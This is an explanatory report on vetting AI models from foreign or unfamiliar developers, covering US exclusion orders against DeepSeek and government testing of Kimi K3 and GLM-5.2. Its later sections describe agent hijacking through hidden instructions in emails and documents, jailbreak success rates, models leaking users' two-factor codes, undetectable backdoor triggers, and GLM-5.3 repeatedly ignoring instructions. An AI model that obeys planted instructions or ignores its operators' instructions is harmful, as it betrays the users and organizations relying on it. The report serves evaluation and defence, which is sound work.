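# How organizations should vet new AI models from foreign or unfamiliar developers

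## What an organization takes on with a new model

Vetting an AI model means deciding whether an organization should use it, for which work and under what conditions, before people come to depend on it. Companies and public bodies have long made such decisions about software and network equipment, but they have to make them more often for AI models. In the first week of December 2026, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, a public tally of the models that developers use, listed new models from Amazon, Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba and an anonymous developer. Many new models are free to download, and many come from companies the organization has never dealt with or whose government it distrusts.

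Kimi K3 is a useful example because it raised most of the difficulties within two weeks. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, announced the model on July 16, 2026. Its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* called K3 the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters, but said it still trailed the strongest American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol. Anyone could use K3 that day through Moonshot's website and software, and the company promised to release the model itself for download by July 27.

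The model's attraction was its price. On the day of the launch, Fortune (2026) reported that businesses around the world were questioning what they paid for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, told the German broadcaster DW that the gap in quality was 1 to 2% and the gap in price was 10 to 20 times. These are an enthusiast's estimates rather than measurements, but many finance departments were hearing similar figures.

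A company that wanted to adopt Kimi K3 the week it launched would have had trouble. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. The download page, Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026), still showed only a countdown clock. President Trump was threatening to block American access to Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions. They complained that Chinese labs had trained their systems on the output of American ones. Beijing called the threats "technological bullying", according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). Bessent's wording, quoted in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*, covered "overseas models"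 generally.

The first government assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), came out on July 23, a week after the launch. In it, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US government's model-testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined little besides K3's skill at cyberattacks. Moonshot released the model's files on July 27, as promised. They came to 1.56 terabytes, and the licence differed from the previous generation's, as Willison (2026) noted that day in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. By September, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", but a buyer in July could not have known there would be no ban.

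### Weights, derivatives and agents

Moonshot made the model's weights available for download. Weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how a model behaves, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), adds that users may also modify such a model and can run it entirely outside the developer's own app. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on computers that the developer or its partners control.

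Open-weight is a weaker term than open-source. The standard definition of open-source AI requires an account of the data used in training, and Mozilla found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined included one. An engineer can run a model made of 2.8 trillion numbers and measure the results, but can't read those numbers line by line, like source code, to learn what the model will do. The engineer also has no full record of what produced them.

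Anyone who can download a model's weights can also change them. A derivative model is made by training an existing model further, compressing it to run on cheaper machines, or merging it with another. Derivatives are very common. Meinhardt and colleagues report that by September 2025, 63% of new derivatives on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, were based on Chinese models. A model with a local company's name on it may therefore derive from one by Alibaba or DeepSeek, and may contain changes that neither company made. This is why there is interest in provenance, the record of who made a model, what they made it from, and whether the copy is unaltered.

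Licences also apply to models derived from the original weights. Moonshot's licence for K2, K3's predecessor, required commercial users to display the name "Kimi K2" in their products once they reached 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. The requirement extended to products built on derivatives of K2. K3 has a different licence, so a company that adopted it could not rely on K2's terms.

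An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as files, email or a command line. Moonshot sells K3 largely on this ability and describes it as running long programming sessions "with minimal human oversight". A chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only if a person acts on it, but an agent with access to a company's files can delete them before anyone looks. An agent also reads web pages, messages and documents written by strangers. This exposes it to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in that material and the agent follows them. So the same model can pose a modest risk when it summarizes press releases and a serious one when it has the password to a payroll system. Approving a model without specifying what it may access therefore does little to limit the risk.

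### Five ways in

The most casual way to use a new model is through the developer's app. An employee can open Kimi.com in a browser, or install Moonshot's desktop agent, and paste in a contract without a purchase order and quite possibly without any manager knowing.

Using the developer's API, or programming interface, is a more deliberate choice than using its app. The organization's own software sends requests to the developer's computers and receives replies, usually under a contract and with monthly billing. The app and the API are both hosted services, meaning that the model runs on someone else's computers. The developer can change or withdraw the models it offers through them, sometimes from one day to the next.

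Open weights allow a third-party host to run the model and sell access to it. Moonshot was preparing such "inference partners" before it published the weights. The host can be in a different country from the developer, so a Dutch firm could use a Chinese model on American machines. The firm would then have to vet both the developer and the host.

With self-hosting, the organization runs downloaded weights on computers it controls. Nobody can change the model from outside, but the organization takes over the expense and upkeep. K3, at 1.56 terabytes, needs specialized servers well beyond what most offices own, although many open-weight models are far smaller. The organization also takes over part of the work of providing safeguards, the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. The downloaded weights retain the effects of that training but don't include any filters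 the developer runs on its own servers.

A model can also arrive inside a product bought from another company. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*, the chief executive of Lindy, a start-up, said it saved millions by moving all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. The move switched Lindy's customers from an American model to a Chinese one without their signing anything. Lindy made the switch public, but some vendors do not disclose which models their products use.

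K3 was available through the first two routes on launch day and through the rest once the weights were released. Each route sends different information to different places, and a rule for one may not cover the others at all. For example, a company that blocks Kimi.com on its network can still be using a K3 derivative inside its customer-service software.

### Foreign and unfamiliar

A developer is foreign if it is subject to a government other than the buyer's own, and unfamiliar if it has no track record or no known identity. People who worry about a model like K3 tend to treat these two complaints as one.

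Alibaba's Qwen models are foreign to an American hospital, but they are well known. In September 2025 they overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, and Meinhardt and colleagues call Qwen a household name in AI circles. Researchers have had years to test them. A start-up that opened last spring in the hospital's own city is subject to the same laws as the hospital, but it is unfamiliar because it has never released anything before. Sometimes a customer can't tell whether a developer is foreign. Tinsel Alpha processed 686 billion tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write text) in its first week on OpenRouter's rankings, but OpenRouter lists its author only as "stealth" and the listing doesn't show which country the developer is in.

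Whether a developer is foreign also depends on where the buyer is. For a bank in Singapore or a ministry in Berlin, Anthropic and OpenAI are the foreign developers. This has practical consequences. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026), the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models a month before K3 appeared.

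The distinction between unfamiliar and foreign developers is worth keeping because time and testing help much more with the first problem than with the second. An unfamiliar developer becomes familiar as it releases models, answers bug reports and lets outsiders examine its work, but ten years of good conduct by a foreign developer do not change its government's legal powers.

### How widely organizations use Chinese models

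Nobody has to report running a downloaded model, so no count of open-weight model use is complete. Meinhardt and colleagues use indirect signs instead, such as downloads from Hugging Face. Chinese developers' models accounted for 17.1% of those downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers' models for 15.8%.

Most of the figures in the press come from OpenRouter, a platform that passes its customers' requests on to several hundred models and counts the tokens. The fullest study, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), is by the platform's own staff and the investment firm a16z. It analyzed records covering more than 100 trillion tokens and put the share of Chinese open-weight models at as little as 1.2% of weekly traffic in late 2024 and nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, with an average of about 13% over the year. Use of newly released open models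 stayed up after the launch weeks, and Aubakirova and colleagues take this as a sign that people were using them for real work rather than out of curiosity.

Later figures need more care because reports calculate shares from different totals. The 61% reported in February 2026 in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) is a share of the tokens handled by the ten most-used models (5.3 trillion of about 8.7 trillion, according to Aigazine), not of all tokens, as the article says. The comparable figure for November 23–29, 2026 is about 90%, based on counts in *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍* (刘 [Liu], 2026), published in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Seven of that week's top ten models were Chinese, and they handled 165.94 trillion of the platform's 252 trillion tokens, or 65.8%. The Chinese share of all tokens was at least that high, since the count leaves out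 Chinese models below tenth place, but the figure does not separate open-weight models from closed ones.

A single DeepSeek model accounted for 100 trillion of those tokens, so one popular, cheap model can shift the whole statistic. In the week to December 7, OpenRouter's own table listed it at 77.8 trillion, down 28%, and the Chinese share of the top ten had fallen to about 85%.

American companies' use of Chinese models has also grown, though at a lower level. Park (2026), citing an investigation by the broadcaster CNBC, reports that Chinese models made up 4.5% of these companies' OpenRouter traffic in the first half of 2025. The share was above 30% every week from February 8, 2026, and had peaked at 46% by early July. After K3's release, eWeek put the share at 60%.

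It is doubtful how well this describes organizations in general. OpenRouter's data leave out developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, self-hosted models and consumer apps, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). They therefore miss a bank that buys Claude through its cloud provider or a laboratory that runs Qwen on its own computers. Token counts also give low-priced models a larger share than spending does. Anthropic had only about 12% of the platform's tokens but roughly half of the spending, according to an analysis that Fortune (2026) cited in August. The figures do show that Chinese models have become an ordinary choice for developers who shop around on price, but not how many hospitals or ministries have chosen them.

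### Four concerns and three positions

The first worry about a new model is hidden behavior, where the model performs well in every trial but acts differently under conditions nobody tested. If someone planted the behavior deliberately, it is called a backdoor, and it appears only in response to a trigger, often a particular word or phrase.

The organization's prompts, documents and computer code go to whoever runs the model, and the law of the place where it runs then applies to them.

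Jurisdictional risk is the risk that a government will compel a developer based in its country to hand over data, alter a product or cut off supply. This risk can exist even if the developer is honest and the model has no flaws.

Waiting has drawbacks too, since the organization keeps paying for its present model or goes without one. At the list prices Park gives, ten billion input tokens cost $1,400 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $50,000 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, though the two models are not equally capable.

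Organizations and governments weigh these concerns differently and take one of three broad positions. Some exclude developers by country, reasoning that examining a product cannot remove a government's power over the company that makes it. Others test each model, wherever it comes from, and decide based on the results. Still others apply the same rules on access, data and monitoring to every model, because they consider neither a developer's nationality nor a good test result enough reason to trust a model.

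## The case for excluding developers by country

People who favor exclusion are concerned about the power a developer's government has over it. They argue that the Chinese state could order DeepSeek to hand over what customers type or to alter the next version, and that inspecting the current model would not prevent this. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin used this argument in a 2026 order removing DeepSeek from US civilian agencies. According to the order, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), Chinese law gives the government's intelligence agencies "extensive authority" to access private companies' infrastructure.

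Supporters of exclusion also doubt that inspection can establish whether even the current version of a model is safe. A test shows only how the model responds to the inputs someone tried, and the trigger for a backdoor could be almost any phrase. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible five-token triggers, and a machine that tried a billion every second would need about 300 million years to get through them. Testers have better methods than trying every phrase, but none can prove that a backdoor is absent. An agency that holds tax records or medical files may be unwilling to accept the remaining doubt.

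American buyers have less reason to accept this doubt because they usually have an alternative. The strongest American models were still ahead of Kimi K3 when it launched, so a company that turned K3 down gave up a low price and open weights but could get its capabilities elsewhere.

Exclusion is worth its cost when p × L > C, where p is the added chance of a serious breach from using the suspect model, L is the loss from such a breach, and C is the extra cost of the substitute. At the list prices Park gives, ten billion input tokens cost $48,600 more with GPT-5.5 than with DeepSeek V4 Flash. If a breach would cost $10 million, paying the premium makes sense once p exceeds about 0.5%. Nobody knows p for a hidden backdoor, and a ministry may well prefer to pay the premium rather than take the risk. A start-up that processes a hundred times as many tokens faces a premium of $4.86 million, so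 for the same possible loss, p would have to be nearly 50% to justify exclusion. The case for exclusion is therefore much stronger for a buyer with sensitive data and modest use than for one whose business depends on cheap tokens.

A country rule is also easy to apply. Staff can write "nothing developed in China" into a purchasing form and block a few web addresses in an afternoon. When the next model appears, they don't have to start again or wait for a government assessment.

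Organizations outside the United States could use the same reasoning. A German ministry could apply it to OpenAI, but it would have more trouble finding substitutes, because a rule against both American and Chinese developers would exclude most of the strongest models.

### How the 2018 Act works

The main American tool for exclusion is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It grew out of a 2017 directive against the Russian security company Kaspersky, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. The Act created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, whose members come from the main security, intelligence, law-enforcement and purchasing agencies. An exclusion order under the Act bars a supplier from federal purchases, and a removal order requires agencies to remove its products from their systems.

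The detailed procedure is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Regulations* (2021). It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone will sabotage a product, add unwanted functions to it or extract data through it to spy on its users or disrupt their work. The rules cover cloud services, software and anything with information technology embedded in it, so they can apply to a model however an agency acquires it.

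A case begins when a council member refers a supplier, an agency head requests a review in writing, or anyone inside or outside government submits information that the council finds credible. Agencies must report any substantial risk they have reasonable grounds to suspect.

The council then considers what data the product can reach, whether it sends data abroad, what ties the supplier has to a foreign government, which countries' laws apply to the supplier, and whether anyone could reduce the risk. The council must carry out "appropriate due diligence", but it can do so by reading information and judging how reliable it is. The rules don't require anyone to test the product, although the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, has a seat on the council.

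Under the Act, officials may not exclude an otherwise qualified supplier solely because it is foreign-owned. They may give weight to the laws of its home country and to whether a federal agency has named that country a foreign adversary. The home government's power over a supplier can therefore count heavily towards exclusion, but the council must still make a case against that particular supplier.

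To recommend an order, the council must summarize its risk assessment, including any significant contrary evidence, and explain why less intrusive measures would not be enough. It then notifies the supplier of the recommendation, the criteria it used, and as much of the evidence as national security allows. The supplier has 30 days to respond, and the council can withdraw its recommendation if the supplier fixes the problem. Officials keep the notice confidential unless an order follows.

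The Secretary of Homeland Security can issue orders for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military and most national security systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies and systems holding especially restricted intelligence. These officials must review each order at least once a year, and they may narrow or cancel it but not broaden it.

An order also affects contractors, but only in their federal work, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Contractors have to check SAM.gov, the government's contracting database, at least every three months and make a "reasonable inquiry" if a new order might affect their supply chain. A company that sells software only to private hospitals has no such duty.

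An agency that can't comply may ask the issuing official for an exception to all or part of the order, for instance to get more time to comply. It has to give a compelling justification and describe any other precautions it will take.

The supplier can challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The judges review the recommendation, the notice, the supplier's reply, the order and whatever the deciding official relied on, but no other material in the council's files.

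A ruling on September 25, 2026, in a case about an American developer, suggests that the court will give the government considerable discretion. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) traces the dispute to Anthropic's contract terms, which prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses", and it refused on February 26. Five days later he declared Claude a supply chain risk, using a separate power in the Act that lets a department act on its own purchases without a recommendation from the council. The judges found, by two votes to one, that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion.

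### The orders against Acronis and DeepSeek

The first exclusion and removal order under the Act was against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company. The Director of National Intelligence barred intelligence agencies from buying from Acronis and ordered them to remove its products from their systems. According to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025), the order took effect on July 11, 2025, appeared on SAM.gov on September 18, and has no end date. The public entry gives almost no reasons. Its wording, reproduced in Mondaq's *Off the Supply Chain*, bases the order on information that officials had given Acronis in its notice, so other companies deciding whether to drop Acronis had no evidence to evaluate.

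Homeland Security disclosed much more about DeepSeek. Its Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 is dated July 24, 2026, and appeared in the Federal Register on October 20. (Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, dates the letter June 26, but The Dispute Index's *DHS DeepSeek federal ban and China's response* (2026) and Bot Mutiny both take July 24 from the signed order.) Civilian agencies had to immediately stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, including through approved product lists and online marketplaces. They also had to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems or seek an exception.

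The order extends to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". This appears to include a customer-service program that an American company built on DeepSeek's downloaded weights. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that agencies may struggle to find such products. The order does not apply to national security systems, systems holding compartmented intelligence, or private use.

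Agencies had 60 days from the order's issuance to request an exception in writing, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) decides on the requests. Bot Mutiny notes that the government did not explain how to count the 60 days. Counted from July 24, the period ended on September 22, four weeks before publication. Mullin encouraged agencies to watch their network traffic, keep fuller logs and flag unusual activity until removal was complete.

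Mullin's reasons vary in strength. The best supported concern DeepSeek's app and hosted service, which collect personal information and send it to servers in China. In the order's footnotes, Mullin cites DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House committee report and an analysis by NowSecure, a security firm, as evidence of "multiple critical vulnerabilities" in the company's iPhone app. Anyone can read the policy, and another laboratory can repeat NowSecure's analysis.

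He then inferred that prompts "may result in the transfer of sensitive data" to China, and that the data "could produce actionable intelligence". This is reasonable if officials paste sensitive material into the app, but he described possibilities rather than known cases. Johnson observes that some of the privacy concerns could also apply to American models.

A third claim, that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", is unsupported. A privacy policy and a study of an iPhone app can't show what is in a model's weights, and a congressional report is not a test of the weights.

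This matters because the order also covers American companies' products that run DeepSeek's weights on American machines. With those products, prompts need not go to China and nobody has to install the iPhone app, so the evidence about those two things doesn't apply and only the unsupported claim about the model is left. The Dispute Index similarly says the order's scope is broader than its discussion of hosted services.

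### Acts of Congress and device bans

Congress had already passed the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) in December 2025. The act has one section on DeepSeek for the military and another for the intelligence agencies.

Section 1532 gave the Defense Department 30 days to remove AI made by DeepSeek or its parent, the investment firm High Flyer, and bars contractors from using such AI in defense contracts, according to ETO's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*. The Secretary may grant waivers case by case. Published summaries differ on how far the section reaches beyond DeepSeek. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a ban that also covers systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which would make it a true country rule. AGORA's *National Defense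 Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* instead describes a definition centered on DeepSeek and High Flyer, with a separate category for companies that are on certain government lists or under foreign influence. A defense contractor would need to read the statute to determine whether it covers another Chinese model, such as Qwen.

Section 6604 applies to the intelligence agencies and names only DeepSeek. It requires them to remove DeepSeek's applications and any successors from their national security systems, and it gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to issue standards for the removal. Carahsoft's *Policy Intelligence Authorization Act FY26* lists limited exceptions for national security and research. The two sections and Mullin's order together cover most of the federal government.

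Several states acted sooner. The governors of Texas, New York and Virginia restricted DeepSeek on government devices in early 2025, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that would also have covered other Chinese models, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). In Virginia's order of February 11, the governor cited both possible access by the Chinese government and studies showing that DeepSeek sent data unencrypted and failed to block harmful prompts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Executive Order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI*. Unencrypted data and weak safeguards are flaws that a developer in any country could have and could fix.

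Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from government devices within about two weeks of the release of the model that made it famous, and the Czech government followed in July 2025. A device ban is quick to impose and deals well with employees' use of the app, but it does much less about vendors' products that contain models derived from DeepSeek's.

### Objections and replies

The day Mullin's order was published, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told the news agency AFP that China opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" and politicizing technology and trade. She did not address Mullin's specific claims about servers or the DeepSeek app.

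Washington's conduct gives some support to the charge that excluding developers by country is political. On February 13, 2026, the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of companies that aid the Chinese military, then withdrew the list minutes later without explanation, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China's Military* (2026). In June, Newsquawk's *US delays blacklisting China's DeepSeek and over 100 Chinese firms* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said the government had delayed the blacklisting to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. The report offers little evidence, but if it is right, the government chose the timing for diplomatic reasons, not because anything about the firms' products had changed.

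CCIA, a trade association of computer and communications companies, criticizes the Anthropic ruling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening what counts as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors less certain. If a dispute over contract terms can end with that label, an outside organization can learn little from the label about whether the product is safe to use.

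Supporters of exclusion can reply that a risk may be real even when politicians find it convenient, and that China excludes foreign suppliers too. In May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced that products from Micron, an American memory-chip maker, had failed a security review. It told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them, citing serious network security risks without describing a particular flaw. Beijing thus claims the discretion that Mao criticized, but this doesn't help a buyer in a third country decide whether either country's suppliers are dangerous.

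A different complaint is that the order is too narrow. DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer in it, as Johnson notes, although American officials have similar concerns about Moonshot and Alibaba. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens" from American models to train their own. Mullin's point about Chinese law applies equally to Moonshot, yet a civilian agency could replace DeepSeek with Moonshot's Kimi K3 without violating his order.

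The Act works supplier by supplier, so officials can't exclude Chinese developers as a class on the basis of ownership. The usual defense is that they have to start somewhere, and that agencies remain free to block other models at their own discretion. But reviewing suppliers one at a time gives up much of what made exclusion attractive. The supplier's right of reply alone takes 30 days, and in that time a developer the council has never examined may release a new model.

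A broader ban would avoid that delay, but applying it would take more than an afternoon. Freshfields, a law firm, warns that the definition of "covered AI" in the 2025 defense legislation has several parts and requires contractors to investigate a model's origins and ownership. Blocking DeepSeek's website requires no such investigation, but vendors that use derivative models may have to do a lot of it because so many derivatives are based on Chinese models.

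Critics can also object that the government has published no test results to support its claim about the models. The council may keep its recommendations private, so outsiders can't check what contrary evidence it found or why it rejected milder measures, such as allowing DeepSeek's weights on American servers. Supporters answer that some of the evidence may be secret for good reason, and that the court can examine whatever the Secretary relied on. Court review gives the supplier some protection, but it doesn't help a hospital or a bank decide whether to follow the government's example.

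Supporters also say that asking for a test misses the point, because no test could prove the model clean. They are right about the hosted service. Its risk comes from where the servers are and which laws apply to them, and testing the model would change neither. The argument is much weaker for weights running on American machines, because nobody can prove that an American model is free of planted behavior either. If lack of proof were enough to exclude a model, it would exclude all of them. To single out Chinese weights, a buyer needs a reason to think a backdoor is more likely in them. The Chinese government's power over its companies is such a reason, but Mullin's stated reasons do not address whether it has ever used that power to plant a behavior in a published model.

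## The case for testing each model

CAISI, another part of the US government, tested three DeepSeek models ten months before Mullin ordered civilian agencies to stop using DeepSeek. Its engineers ran the weights on their own computers, attacked the models and published the results. They reported serious weaknesses but did not report malware in the weights. People who favor testing want decisions about every model to start with tests like these.

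Daniel Remler argues in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that the US government should test Chinese models, publish the results, write standards that a model from any country could pass, and base restrictions on the evidence. Remler led AI diplomacy at the State Department and is now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. He opposes a quick ban because it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and because without published evidence it looks arbitrary to businesses and allied governments.

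The standards would begin as advice because NIST can't make its guidelines binding. Remler cites as a precedent SP 800-171, NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive but unclassified information, which later became a condition of defense contracts. He expects cloud companies and large buyers to adopt the standards first and federal purchasing offices to follow. He estimates that regular testing would cost $60 million a year.

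Cloud companies do little of this testing. Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, according to Just Security. In its current documentation, Microsoft says that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves safety evaluation to the customer. A company that rents a Chinese open-weight model from an American cloud provider can't assume that the provider has tested it.

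Remler's last step depends less on testing than the others. He would use a Commerce Department program that can bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese APIs, and he offers two precedents. One is the 2025 rule on Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars, for which test results could help set the technical limits. The other is the 2024 ban on Kaspersky, which Commerce based on Russian law and the software's deep access to customers' computers. Under that precedent, officials could bar a developer even if its models had passed every test. Buyers can adopt Remler's other steps without this one.

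### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows the method most clearly. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, released the open-weight model in June 2026, and CAISI published its assessment the next month.

The testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and installed them on CAISI's own cloud servers. They chose a compressed version, which stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own customers. They used Z.ai's recommended settings and repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores. Reproducing those scores showed that the installation worked and that compression hadn't noticeably damaged the model. Any company that tests a model itself can do the same check to make sure a poor result isn't caused by a badly configured server.

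On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites programs in another programming language, they scored 41.7% and 78.0%. One possible reason the gap grew from about 6 points to 36 is that developers' training data often include public test questions, which raises scores without making a model more useful. The two tests also measure different skills, so this may not explain the whole difference. Z.ai had placed its model between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on programming, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

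CAISI combines many such scores using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. That 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

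CAISI also gives the gap in months. It found V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, and GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old when Z.ai's model came out. This figure is convenient for buyers because a company that was satisfied with its American model last winter probably doesn't need to worry about a six-month gap.

To check GLM-5.2's safeguards, the testers sent it thirty requests for help with plainly malicious hacking. It refused most of them, even when the testers added a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around refusals. But when they ran it as an agent on ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

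CAISI treats these figures as a minimum, because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals completely. How much weak refusals matter depends on who will use the model. A bank whose accountants use it to sort invoices has little to fear from weak refusals on biology, but a company that puts it in a public chatbot has reason to worry.

### How a hijacking test works

A hijacking test matters more to most companies, because the victim of a hijacking is the model's own user. The tester gives an agent an ordinary job, such as summarizing the day's email, and hides an attacker's instruction in one of the messages. If the agent follows the instruction, the hijacking has succeeded. The test runs in a simulated office with invented data, so it doesn't expose any real files.

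The result of a test depends heavily on how hard the tester tries. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests from January 2025 on an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the most resistant models. The best existing attack worked 11% of the time. The testers then worked with the UK's AI Security Institute to write attacks tailored to that model, and the best of these worked 81% of the time. In another experiment, which used five tasks an attacker might want the agent to do, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

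CAISI took account of these lessons when it tested GLM-5.2. The testers chose four tasks an attacker might want done and hid the attacks in emails, calendar entries or documents. For each combination of task and hiding place, they used one set of cases to find the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, then measured that attack on another set. None of the selected attacks ever hijacked GLM-5.2. The testers then had a program keep inventing new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered only one task and one hiding place, so it is much weaker evidence about the agent a company might build.

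CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model. Success rates differed sharply among them, and more capable models were not always safer.

A standard that required perfect resistance would therefore fail every model, including the American ones. A workable threshold must allow some failures, and how many depends on the job. Suppose each malicious message has a 1% chance of hijacking an agent. If attempts are independent, an agent that reads 100 such messages has a 63% chance of being hijacked at least once. The same model may be acceptable for work on internal documents that no outsider can edit. Remler writes that a model that passed his standards "would be considered safe", but a buyer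 would still have to decide whether it was safe for the intended job.

### Results from DeepSeek to GLM-5.3

The best-known results date from September 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow malicious instructions. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The full report has figures for particular attacks. DeepSeek R1 tried to send an attacker the user's two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models, according to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

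These large differences apply only to the models CAISI tested, not to DeepSeek in general. In June 2026, Remler (2026) repeated the figure of 12 in *Red Lines* as a comparison between DeepSeek-based agents and American ones. By then, CAISI had evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro but had not published any hijacking results for it. GLM-5.2's performance a month later is a good reason not to assume that all Chinese models are equally easy to hijack.

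UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of cyber tests in their joint assessment of Kimi K3 because of how the model was hosted. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on a test of their ability to write attacks against Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% on the same test in CAISI's own July report, so a gap of two or three points between models may not reflect a real difference in ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

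More groups tested Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) note in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that in September 2026 CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. In their own tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Irregular, a private security firm, found that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once and, in separate tests, repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

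For a buyer, the most useful finding in that list is probably that the model ignored instructions. That problem mainly endangers the organizations that use the model, whereas its ability to attack networks endangers everyone once the weights are public, and a hospital is no safer from such attacks if it declines to adopt the model. Government testers have understandably concentrated on the national danger, so purchasing departments have many pages to read about exploits and few about reliability.

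### Scoring agreement with the Chinese state

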